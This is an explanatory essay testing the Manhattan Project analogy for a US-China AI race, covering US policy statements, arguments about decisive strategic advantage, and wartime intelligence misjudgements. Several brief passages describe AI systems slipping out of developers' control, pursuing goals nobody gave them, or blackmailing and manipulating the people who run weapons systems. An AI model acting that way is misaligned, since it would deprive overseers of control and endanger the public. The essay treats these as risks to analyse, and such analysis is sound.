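# Historical analogies for an AI arms race, and their limits

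## What is an AI arms race, and why is it compared with the Manhattan Project?

An AI arms race is a competition between states, above all the United States and China, to build more powerful artificial intelligence than their rivals have. Officials, company heads and researchers often compare it with the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that produced the first atomic bombs in 1945. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that analysts have also compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and even contact with extraterrestrials, but she judges that the comparison to nuclear weapons has prevailed.

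The comparison comes with the claim that whoever develops advanced AI first can keep it from rivals and under control for long enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on everyone else. The United States built the atomic bomb first, and no other country had one for four years. How far that example applies to AI depends partly on how the terms are defined.

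### Arms race, technology race, AGI

In an arms race, rival states build up military capability in response to each other, so each new battleship or missile on one side gives the other a reason to build more. A technology race is a competition to develop a technology first, whether or not it is a weapon. Parts of the AI competition fit the definition of an arms race, such as the work of rival armed forces on autonomous drones. The competition as a whole fits it poorly, because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses across the whole economy, and private companies build most of it to sell to customers. The defence analyst Paul Scharre made this objection in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2021. Many scholars share it and describe the competition as a technology race that may include arms races over particular weapons.

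When people name a finishing line for the race, it is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Writers on strategy tend not to distinguish the two, and *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) explains why. A machine with human-level understanding would still have a computer's speed and memory, so it would be superhuman in many areas from the start. For example, a program that could follow high-school English could memorise all of Wikipedia. The machine might also improve its own design, then use the better design to improve itself again, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Levin and Maas think that this prospect, together with the economic and military gains, could give the first state with AGI geopolitical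 dominance.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The order's text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Its definition, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers exactly the systems that American law already defined as artificial intelligence: any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. For now, a federal document that promises leadership in super intelligence may be referring to AI of any kind.

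The United States and China are also probably pursuing different goals. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He said they want to put AI to use and are developing everything from chips to applications for that purpose. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the USCC, a congressional advisory body, describes one way this could benefit China. Chinese factories that run freely available models collect industrial data, and because these models need less computing power, China could build advantages in its physical economy even if American controls on advanced chips succeed. If this is right, the United States could reach AGI first and still trail China in applying AI, which matters more to China.

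### Two ways to contain a capability

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers spend heavily on the training that sets these numbers, but the result is a file, and whoever copies the file has the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download this file.

Model weights matter because "containing" a powerful technology can mean two things. It can mean exclusive possession, where rivals do not have the capability and cannot soon copy, steal or match it. It can also mean control, where the AI system does what its developers intend and they can stop it. People who argue from the Manhattan Project usually assume both. There was little reason to separate the two in 1945, since an atomic bomb, accidents aside, explodes only when somebody sets it off. The American government could more or less assume that it controlled its own weapons, and worry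 about those of other countries.

A state that is first to AGI gains the advantage it raced for only if it has both exclusive possession of the system and control over it, for long enough to use its lead. With AI, it could have one without the other. A government could guard a system's weights perfectly and still find that the system pursues goals nobody gave it. Developers could also have a system firmly under control but lose the weights to a thief, who would then have an equally controllable copy.

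### The project and the dates

Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, recounts the history of the original project in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. In 1939, Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt to urge research into the military uses of uranium. Roosevelt's government set up a small committee, which achieved little for several years. Encouraged by British calculations, officials then expanded the work and handed it to the Army Corps of Engineers. Vannevar Bush, the scientist who administered it, guessed that it would cost $400 million, but it ended up costing about $2 billion. At its peak in June 1944, the project employed around 125,000 people, nearly one American in a thousand, and most of them did not know what they were making.

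The physicists at Los Alamos are the best-remembered part of the Manhattan Project, but their laboratory accounted for only 4% of the spending. About 80% went to Hanford and Oak Ridge, the sites that produced the plutonium and enriched uranium. The project was highly secret. Roosevelt paid for the early work out of discretionary funds to avoid having to explain it to an appropriations committee, and officials turned away congressmen who asked about it. Soviet spies infiltrated the project despite the secrecy.

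| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, discover nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms |
| August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt |
| 1942 | The US Army takes over the bomb programme, and the Manhattan Project begins |
| July 1945 | The United States explodes the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test, New Mexico |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
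| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| November 1952 | The United States tests the first full thermonuclear device, in which a fission explosion ignites a far larger fusion reaction |
| August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb that draws part of its energy from fusion |
| November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests its first two-stage thermonuclear bomb, comparable in principle to the American device of 1952 |

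The nuclear monopoly is the period from July 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Its length is an example of lead time, which is how long after the first actor the second reaches the same capability. The United States' lead over the Soviet Union was a little over four years for the atomic bomb and about three for the two-stage thermonuclear weapon. A racing state needs to know both the lead time and the conversion time, which is how long the leader needs to turn a technical lead into usable military, economic or political power.

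### Who makes the comparison, and what they ask for

The most explicit call for an AI Manhattan Project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China. In its annual report, sent to Congress on 19 November 2024 (USCC, *2024 Executive Summary*, 2024), the commission's first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it (USCC, *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, 2024). The commission said Congress should let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also said Congress should have the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest grade in the system the government uses to make suppliers fill its orders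 before other customers'.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. They named no budget. Neither of their two actions addresses the theft of model weights or control of the finished system, though tighter export controls, which relate to exclusive possession, appear further down the list. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China and little interest in Washington in regulating AI companies as the context for their proposal.

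Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, took up the comparison the same month at laboratories that grew out of the wartime project and are now run by his department. He called AI "the next race" at Los Alamos and Sandia, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025). On 28 February he told reporters at Oak Ridge, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," and said the United States had to win this race just as it had to win the earlier one, according to WPLN, a Tennessee radio station.

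Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared AI to the Manhattan Project at an event where more than a thousand government scientists tried out commercial AI models. He used the comparison to call for more power stations. In his written statement, published in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), he said the country would win, "but first, we must unleash our energy dominance". In the same release, Chuck Fleischmann, the congressman who chairs the House panel on energy spending, spoke of winning "the AI Arms Race". Wright later posted on social media that "The AI race is the second Manhattan project", as The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported.

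The comparison entered presidential policy on 24 November 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14363, published as the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). Its opening section says America is "in a race for global technology dominance" and needs a national effort comparable "in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its instructions are much more modest. Trump directed the energy secretary to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific datasets and AI models into a single research platform. The secretary was also to list at least 20 scientific challenges within 60 days, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one of them within 270 days, if Congress supplied the money. The order mentions neither AGI nor China. On the same day, the White House's *President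 Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) named the Apollo Program as the inspiration.

Levin and Maas provide a benchmark for such claims of scale. They estimated in 2020 that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to some $80 billion a year at the time of writing. In their account, an AGI programme would resemble the Manhattan Project if it had massive funding and strategic urgency. The Genesis Mission is described in urgent terms, but its funding after a year consisted of just over $5 billion committed by about 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion in computing and other help from industry, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. Darío Gil, its director, said that lack of money was limiting it and called it "a decade-long endeavor",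 whereas the Manhattan Project took about three and a half years.

During 2026 officials continued to argue for coming first in AI, often without mentioning the atomic bomb. In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the Genesis Mission before a House committee. *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), a report carried by ChinaTechNews.com, says he warned that the United States "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower," while Republican members presented the mission as a contest with China. In October, Trump put his intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new body on AI policy, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes Clayton's reasoning that "the risk of not being first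 is high."

### How to test an argument from analogy

Someone who argues from analogy claims that a new case resembles a known one in certain respects and infers that it will also turn out the same way in another. The argument is strong when the shared features caused the outcome in the known case. It is weak when those features are striking but did not cause the outcome, when a difference between the cases would prevent the same outcome, or when the arguer misremembers what happened.

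Levin and Maas argue that money could produce a bomb so quickly because, by 1942, physicists had divided the problem into parts, such as isotope separation, metallurgy and the design of explosive lenses, that separate teams could work on at the same time. They say such a problem has a large "surface area". Ten years earlier the theory was too immature, and they doubt that even 40% of national income, spent from 1932, would have produced a bomb by 1935. A crash programme for AGI would therefore resemble the Manhattan Project in the respect that matters only if AGI research can be divided in the same way. Officials who make the comparison mostly cite a dangerous rival and a sense of urgency, neither of which shows whether it can.

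People also draw several different conclusions from the wartime project, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Some cite it to show that a government can speed up a technology, and others to show that the winner gets a lasting advantage. Gibbons notes that advocates of international regulation draw on the same nuclear history to support treaties and inspectors. The record up to August 1945 is decent evidence that a state can speed up a well-understood engineering task. It provides almost no evidence about the value of being first, because the bomb's value depended on what the Soviet Union did next and what the Americans managed to do in the meantime. Americans at the time misjudged this value. Wellerstein writes that postwar policy rested on deeply incorrect assumptions, including that there was a single atomic "secret" and that the monopoly would last a long time.

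Two books are the standard works on how such reasoning fails in government. In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), the historian Ernest May argued that officials tend to seize on the first parallel that comes to mind and seldom look for others or ask where it breaks down. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined how American officials used the Korean War as a parallel when they decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. In 1950 communist North Korea had invaded the non-communist South, and American intervention had saved the South. Vietnam was also divided between a communist north and a non-communist south, so President Johnson's advisers inferred that intervention could work again. They also feared that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea when American troops neared its border, and Khong attributes their choice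 of gradual over all-out bombing to this fear.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, had set out the differences between Korea and South Vietnam in an October 1964 memorandum. In Korea, the United States had a United Nations mandate and a stable government to defend, and it faced an army that had openly crossed a border. In South Vietnam, it was supporting a succession of weak governments against an insurgency fed by infiltration. These differences affected whether outside troops could win, but they did not change his colleagues' minds, and South Vietnam fell in 1975.

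Politicians may choose a policy first and pick an analogy afterwards to sell it. Khong replied to this objection that Johnson's advisers also relied on the Korea analogy in private, where they had nobody to persuade. For AI, the public record doesn't settle whether the analogy shapes policy or only helps to sell it. An energy secretary speaking at Oak Ridge has an obvious reason to mention the Manhattan Project, because the site was part of it, and the Genesis order invokes the project for a much smaller kind of programme. The USCC's recommendation is harder to dismiss as salesmanship, since the commissioners took a goal, a method and a reason for haste from the wartime project.

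## When would a lead in AI be decisive?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014) summarizes his argument in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter. In past technology races, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a gap matters depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it, a transition Bostrom calls the takeoff.

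A takeoff can accelerate because AI can do AI research. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier part of the same guide, describes a "crossover" after which most further improvement comes from the AI itself. A project that reaches the crossover a few months late may still be far behind when the leader has superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days, the leader finishes before the next project has begun its own, but if it lasts decades, rivals have time to hire the leader's staff and copy its products. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years might or might not give the leader a decisive lead.

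Grace's guide includes a dissent by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. He wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. This is a strong objection to the idea that a laboratory could take over the world, but a great power starts with a much larger share of the world's resources, so it needs a much smaller gain.

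### Could slow progress produce a decisive lead?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead in AI could be decisive without a sudden jump. He assumed that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, only 10 to 100 times faster. Several times in the past 300 years, he claimed, the strongest state could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, fighter planes 30 years newer than their opponents would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a 30-year lead would shrink to between three years and about four months, and technology projects often have leads of that size. He put the chance of one project gaining a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30% or more.

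To explain why the lead would last, Kokotajlo imagined projects that each discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard them. Everyone can use the published ideas, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with and discovers new ones fastest. The leader therefore pulls away even if the rest of the world combined discovers more.

Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 a year. The rival needs three years to catch up. If progress speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 100 a year and needs less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 such ideas. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance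 between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, just as published research speeds up both projects, the gap in seconds shrinks.

He still believes that faster progress reduces the lead a state needs, and that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. The 30-year figure is doubtful, though. Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and he compares armed forces that already have their new weapons. A state with a new AI system is closer to having only the blueprints, and Germany could not have fought the world of 1910 with the blueprints of 1939.

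### Five conditions

For a lead in AI to be decisive, five things have to be true:

1. The lead is real. The leader's system is better at something that matters for power, and not only at tests.
2. Rivals do not copy or steal the system.
3. The system stays under its developers' control.
4. The leader converts the system into usable power before rivals catch up.
5. Rivals neither find a way to counter it nor attack first.

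Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has an 80% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. The conclusion can therefore be unlikely even when every step of the argument is likely.

But the conditions are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities can give a result that is too high or too low. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, laboratories are secure and rivals are slow to respond, and each condition has a 98% chance of holding. In the other, laboratories leak and rivals are alert, and each condition has a 62% chance. The average for each condition is still 80%, but the chance that all five hold rises to about 50%.

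Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Rapid growth gives rivals less time to catch up, but it also gives developers less time to make sure they control the system. In the extreme case, each of the five conditions fails 20% of the time and no two ever fail together, so one always fails and the leader never succeeds. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 80%. The sound method is to estimate the probability of each condition given that the previous ones have held.

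### Comparing conversion, lead and reaction times

A lead is decisive only if the conversion time is shorter than both the lead time and the rivals' reaction time, which is how long rivals need to blunt the lead without matching it, for instance by protecting their networks, sabotaging the project or attacking it. All three are measured from when the leader first has the capability, so rivals who see it coming can shorten their reaction time by preparing. Theft can cut the lead time to almost nothing. Meeting this condition is not enough, because the leader must also control the system and gain enough power from it.

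The capability advantage a lead provides depends on how fast capability is growing. If both sides' capability doubles at the same steady rate, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 2^(lead time / doubling time). The two examples below use assumed numbers, with a six-month lead in both.

| | Slow growth | Fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 6 months | 6 months |
| Doubling time | 12 months | 1 month |
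| Capability ratio | 2^(6/12) ≈ 1.4 | 2^(6/1) = 64 |
| Conversion time | 36 months | 4 months |
| Rivals' reaction time | 24 months | 8 months |
| Does the leader pass? | No | Yes |

In the slow case, rivals match the original system two and a half years before the leader has finished turning it into power. In the fast case, the leader finishes two months before rivals catch up. But if conversion requires new factories and takes 18 months, the leader fails even with the same 64-fold ratio. It also fails if rivals can disable its data centres within a month.

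Real progress could fall between the two. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which growth is continuous but very quick. In the model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years.

The test assumes that a rival can defend itself once it matches the system the leader started with. This is roughly true of nuclear deterrence, where a few dozen warheads that survive an attack can deter a state with thousands. It is less true of contests such as finding software flaws before the other side does. In the fast example, the leader keeps improving too and stays 64 times ahead, so a rival that reached the leader's old level could remain exposed, which makes the test too strict for contests of this kind.

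A ratio of test scores doesn't measure the capability ratio, and neither ratio measures relative power. On a test marked out of 100, no system can score 64 times as much as one that scores 50. A score of 90 against 45 doesn't mean twice the ability, because the extra questions answered may be trivial or extremely hard. Power depends on what a state can do with the ability. For example, being 64 times better at breaking into networks gives no advantage against a weapon with no network connection. A small edge in finding submarines could matter a great deal if it exposed the last hidden one.

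### The case for racing

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case for racing in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists, who would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

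His most original argument is that a larger lead makes AI development safer, because the leader can "cash in" part of it, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that it can trust its systems. A leader two years ahead could do this without losing its lead, unlike one only two months ahead. Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could provide the same safety. In the 1980s, when each superpower had thousands of warheads, a country that cheated on an arms treaty by building some more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win the race by cheating. He therefore wants the United States to win first. Once China could see that it had lost, Washington would offer it non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

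The Gulf War supports a weaker conclusion than he draws from it. The coalition had bought its weapons and trained with them for years, so it had already turned its technological lead into military power before the war began. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The victors also did not impose their will on Iraq's government, since Saddam Hussein remained in power for another 12 years.

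The safety argument is sound up to a point, since a leader 24 months ahead that pauses for six months still has 18 months to turn its lead into a decisive advantage. But that is only a reason to want a lead, and racing produces one only if the rival neither speeds up in response nor steals the leader's models. Aschenbrenner himself described infiltrating American laboratories as trivially easy for China. If he was right, faster American research would mostly have improved both countries' models, and protecting model weights would have done more for the American lead than faster research.

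### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply to this case in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. But they argue that the same assumptions that make the race worth winning also make it self-defeating.

If China believes that an American project will leave it defenceless, it has reason to steal the system or attack the project before it succeeds. Good security makes theft harder, which makes an attack more attractive. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not realise what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its enormous data centres make that unlikely. Or China might think it could still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves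 the leader no time to spend on safety. The comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants would therefore also give a rival the strongest reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a gradual lead is unlikely to be decisive, because losing states would see defeat coming and the technology would spread. To be decisive, a lead would therefore have to grow extremely fast, which is when developers are most likely to lose control of the AI. If they keep control, the few people who command the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

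They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does but would rather race if the other races. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone scores 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. The two sides of the debate disagree mainly about the value of racing alone. If a government thinks that racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

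Katzke and Futerman also show how a government could rationally accept a terrible risk. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China builds one if they hold back, which they consider just as bad. They will build it. But this calculation leaves out war. If building it also carries a separate 15% chance of a catastrophic war, the risk of disaster rises to 23.5% and holding back becomes safer. Inspections would make holding back safer still if they reduced the chance that China is building one. Kokotajlo now favours this kind of approach. In an interview with Lawfare, he discussed *AI 2040*, a plan he co-wrote to delay superintelligence through openness between the United States and China.

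The trap doesn't always hold, because governments can be unsure whether superintelligence would be decisive. A leader who puts the chance at 10% may think that is enough to justify spending billions on AI, but far too low to justify bombing a nuclear power's data centres. If leaders on both sides reason this way, both states race and neither attacks. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, the strategist Karl Mueller suggests that China could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can and then put the technology to better use. An attack would spoil that plan. The danger of war is therefore less certain than Katzke and Futerman suggest, though an American lead that China can follow so easily isn't decisive.

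### Nuclear weapons and factories

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would be decisive. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to let one state safely invade or dictate to another that has well-protected nuclear weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Vast economic growth from AI would not change this, because a nuclear state only needs to be able to destroy some of an attacker's cities to deter an invasion.

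To escape that threat, a leader would need either a first strike that destroys nearly every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon lists cheap ways to frustrate both. The weaker state could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use missiles that change course at random or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. If AI made missile submarines easy to find at sea, they could move to lakes such as Superior or Baikal. The attacker also couldn't rehearse such a strike, so it would be relying on thousands of steps never tested together.

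If a state has 200 hidden or mobile weapons and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys all 200 only about 13% of the time. At 99.9% each, it succeeds about 82% of the time, which still leaves almost a one-in-five chance of nuclear retaliation. The chances would not be independent if a single software flaw disabled every weapon at once, which is why defenders disconnect their systems and keep several kinds of weapon.

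Fearon also objects that turning a lead in AI into military power would take time. An AI system might design a brilliant drone swarm, but people must still build the factories, organise production and settle many details over which individuals and departments disagree, and the armed forces must then learn to use the drones. He thinks the greatest military gains may go to the country that makes its defence industry radically more efficient, which is largely a political and organisational problem. These delays also affect the defender's countermeasures, but the attacker has to finish an entire new arsenal, while the defender often only needs to hide or modify weapons it already has.

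He concedes that if one state alone could block every intrusion into its own networks and disable its enemy's military communications, its conventional forces could become much more powerful, at least for a while. He does not know whether this is realistic.

### What would an intelligence explosion change?

An intelligence explosion would shorten the doubling time, so a few months' lead could separate human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. Aschenbrenner expected that transition to take about a year, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. An intelligence explosion would also weaken Fearon's argument that defenders will find a countermeasure, because they would have only weeks to find one against a system that kept improving.

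Superintelligence would shorten the time needed to turn a technical lead into military power, but far more in some areas than in others. A leader can copy a hacking program onto more computers in hours, while building another shipyard takes much longer. Robots might eventually build factories quickly, but even Situational Awareness says it could take up to a decade for the leader's economy to dwarf its rivals'. If the lead is only a few months, the case for a decisive advantage rests on what a superintelligence could do before robot industry exists. Aschenbrenner suggests hacking that shuts down enemy forces, swarms of small drones that threaten enemy leaders, and engineered diseases.

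Aschenbrenner and Fearon come closest to agreeing about hacking, because it needs few factories and could disable many weapons through a shared weakness. Fearon replies that damage to command networks would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the networks recovered. States can also disconnect their most important systems before any intelligence explosion begins. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could quickly brainwash or blackmail the people who run those systems, although he considers effective mind control fanciful.

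A temporary advantage also pressures its holder to act quickly. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it at once, and that whoever is about to come second has a strong incentive to prevent this. A leader that rushes can't also use its lead to work on safety. It would have to trust a system it had tested for only a few weeks to attack a nuclear-armed state, with no way to rehearse the attack.

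## Do states in a race judge their rivals correctly?

A state deciding whether to race has to judge what its rival is doing, and rivals try to hide it. Americans misjudged their rivals badly in two of the races that people now compare with AI. In the summer of 1942, leading American scientists feared that Germany was ahead in building an atomic bomb, just as the German authorities were deciding not to build one. In the late 1950s, American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1961, but it had only about four that year.

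### The German bomb programme

Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years. The discovery of fission in Berlin in 1938 suggested how to start one, and German physicists could see this as well as he did. The letter he and Einstein prepared for Roosevelt the next summer was still quite cautious. In it, Einstein calls a uranium bomb conceivable but far from certain, and imagines one arriving by boat and destroying a port (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

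In his letter to Roosevelt, Einstein (1939) offered only two pieces of evidence about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments on uranium. This was thin evidence of a bomb project. Roosevelt did not receive the letter until October 1939 (Library of Congress, 2020), after Germany had invaded Poland.

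The fear was still reasonable. Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. According to HistoryNet, the Allies also knew of German uranium research that had begun two years before their own. They also saw the Germans quickly rebuild a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which is used in one kind of reactor, after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it.

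American fears of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He was largely right to assume that German physicists understood the problem as well as he did, but wrong to infer that their government would make the same choice as his. He was also arguing for a faster American programme, and the prospect of a German bomb strengthened his case.

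The German authorities considered the same choice at almost the same time. Their physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. It would also take materials and workers that the arms industry needed. Germany continued small-scale reactor research but, as the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* explains, never turned it into an industrial programme like the American one. The Germans also misjudged their rival, thinking it extremely unlikely that anyone else would build a bomb during the war.

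By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany was making no real progress toward an atomic bomb. The British had a spy at a German scientific publisher, they could follow Heisenberg's movements more easily than they would have expected if he were leading a secret bomb project, and they saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this conclusion as final while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. His caution was reasonable, because spies can miss a secret factory. But a commander who demands proof that a rival has no programme can justify continuing his own almost indefinitely.

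Groves had sent his own investigators to Europe, a group of scientists and intelligence officers called the Alsos mission. They followed the Allied armies, seized papers, questioned physicists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 they reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several nuclear scientists at the university. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from the papers there that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in any reasonable time. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945, after Alsos had captured the German scientists and their uranium.

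### Why did only one scientist leave?

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He explained why he left in a 1985 article, part of which the Nuclear Museum reprints as *Rotblat Account*. He recalled Groves remarking at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat also saw how long the work was taking the Americans, even with all their resources, and inferred that the Germans were unlikely to finish first. In an interview included in *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he stayed in case they found a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up long before, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

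Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for this reason. Colleagues who stayed most often told him that they wanted to see whether the theory was right and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that even these people were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide what to do with the bomb. A more idealistic reason to stay was the belief that only the bomb's use on Japan would make the public understand it well enough to prevent a nuclear war later. Robert Oppenheimer and many others held this belief, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1994).

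Secrecy made it harder for others to follow Rotblat. When he asked to leave Los Alamos, the intelligence chief there produced a dossier in which agents accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that they had invented much of it. The chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so colleagues who might have agreed with him never heard his argument.

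Rotblat wrote 40 years later and may have remembered his motives as simpler than they were. But his story about Groves is plausible, because Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy within about two weeks of taking charge.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the Gaither committee, a panel of experts advising President Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling dangerously behind. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. With a few hundred ICBMs, the Soviet Union might have been able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

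In 1958, Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a young analyst at RAND, which worked for the Air Force. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls that Air Force and CIA analysts that year expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred ICBMs almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, possibly as early as 1959, and thousands later in the 1960s. Ellsberg and another young colleague did not join RAND's generous pension scheme because they doubted they would live to collect from it.

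The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In fact, the Soviet Union built very few of its first ICBM and waited for a better one, because the missile took hours to prepare for launch and needed an enormous launch pad that was hard to hide.

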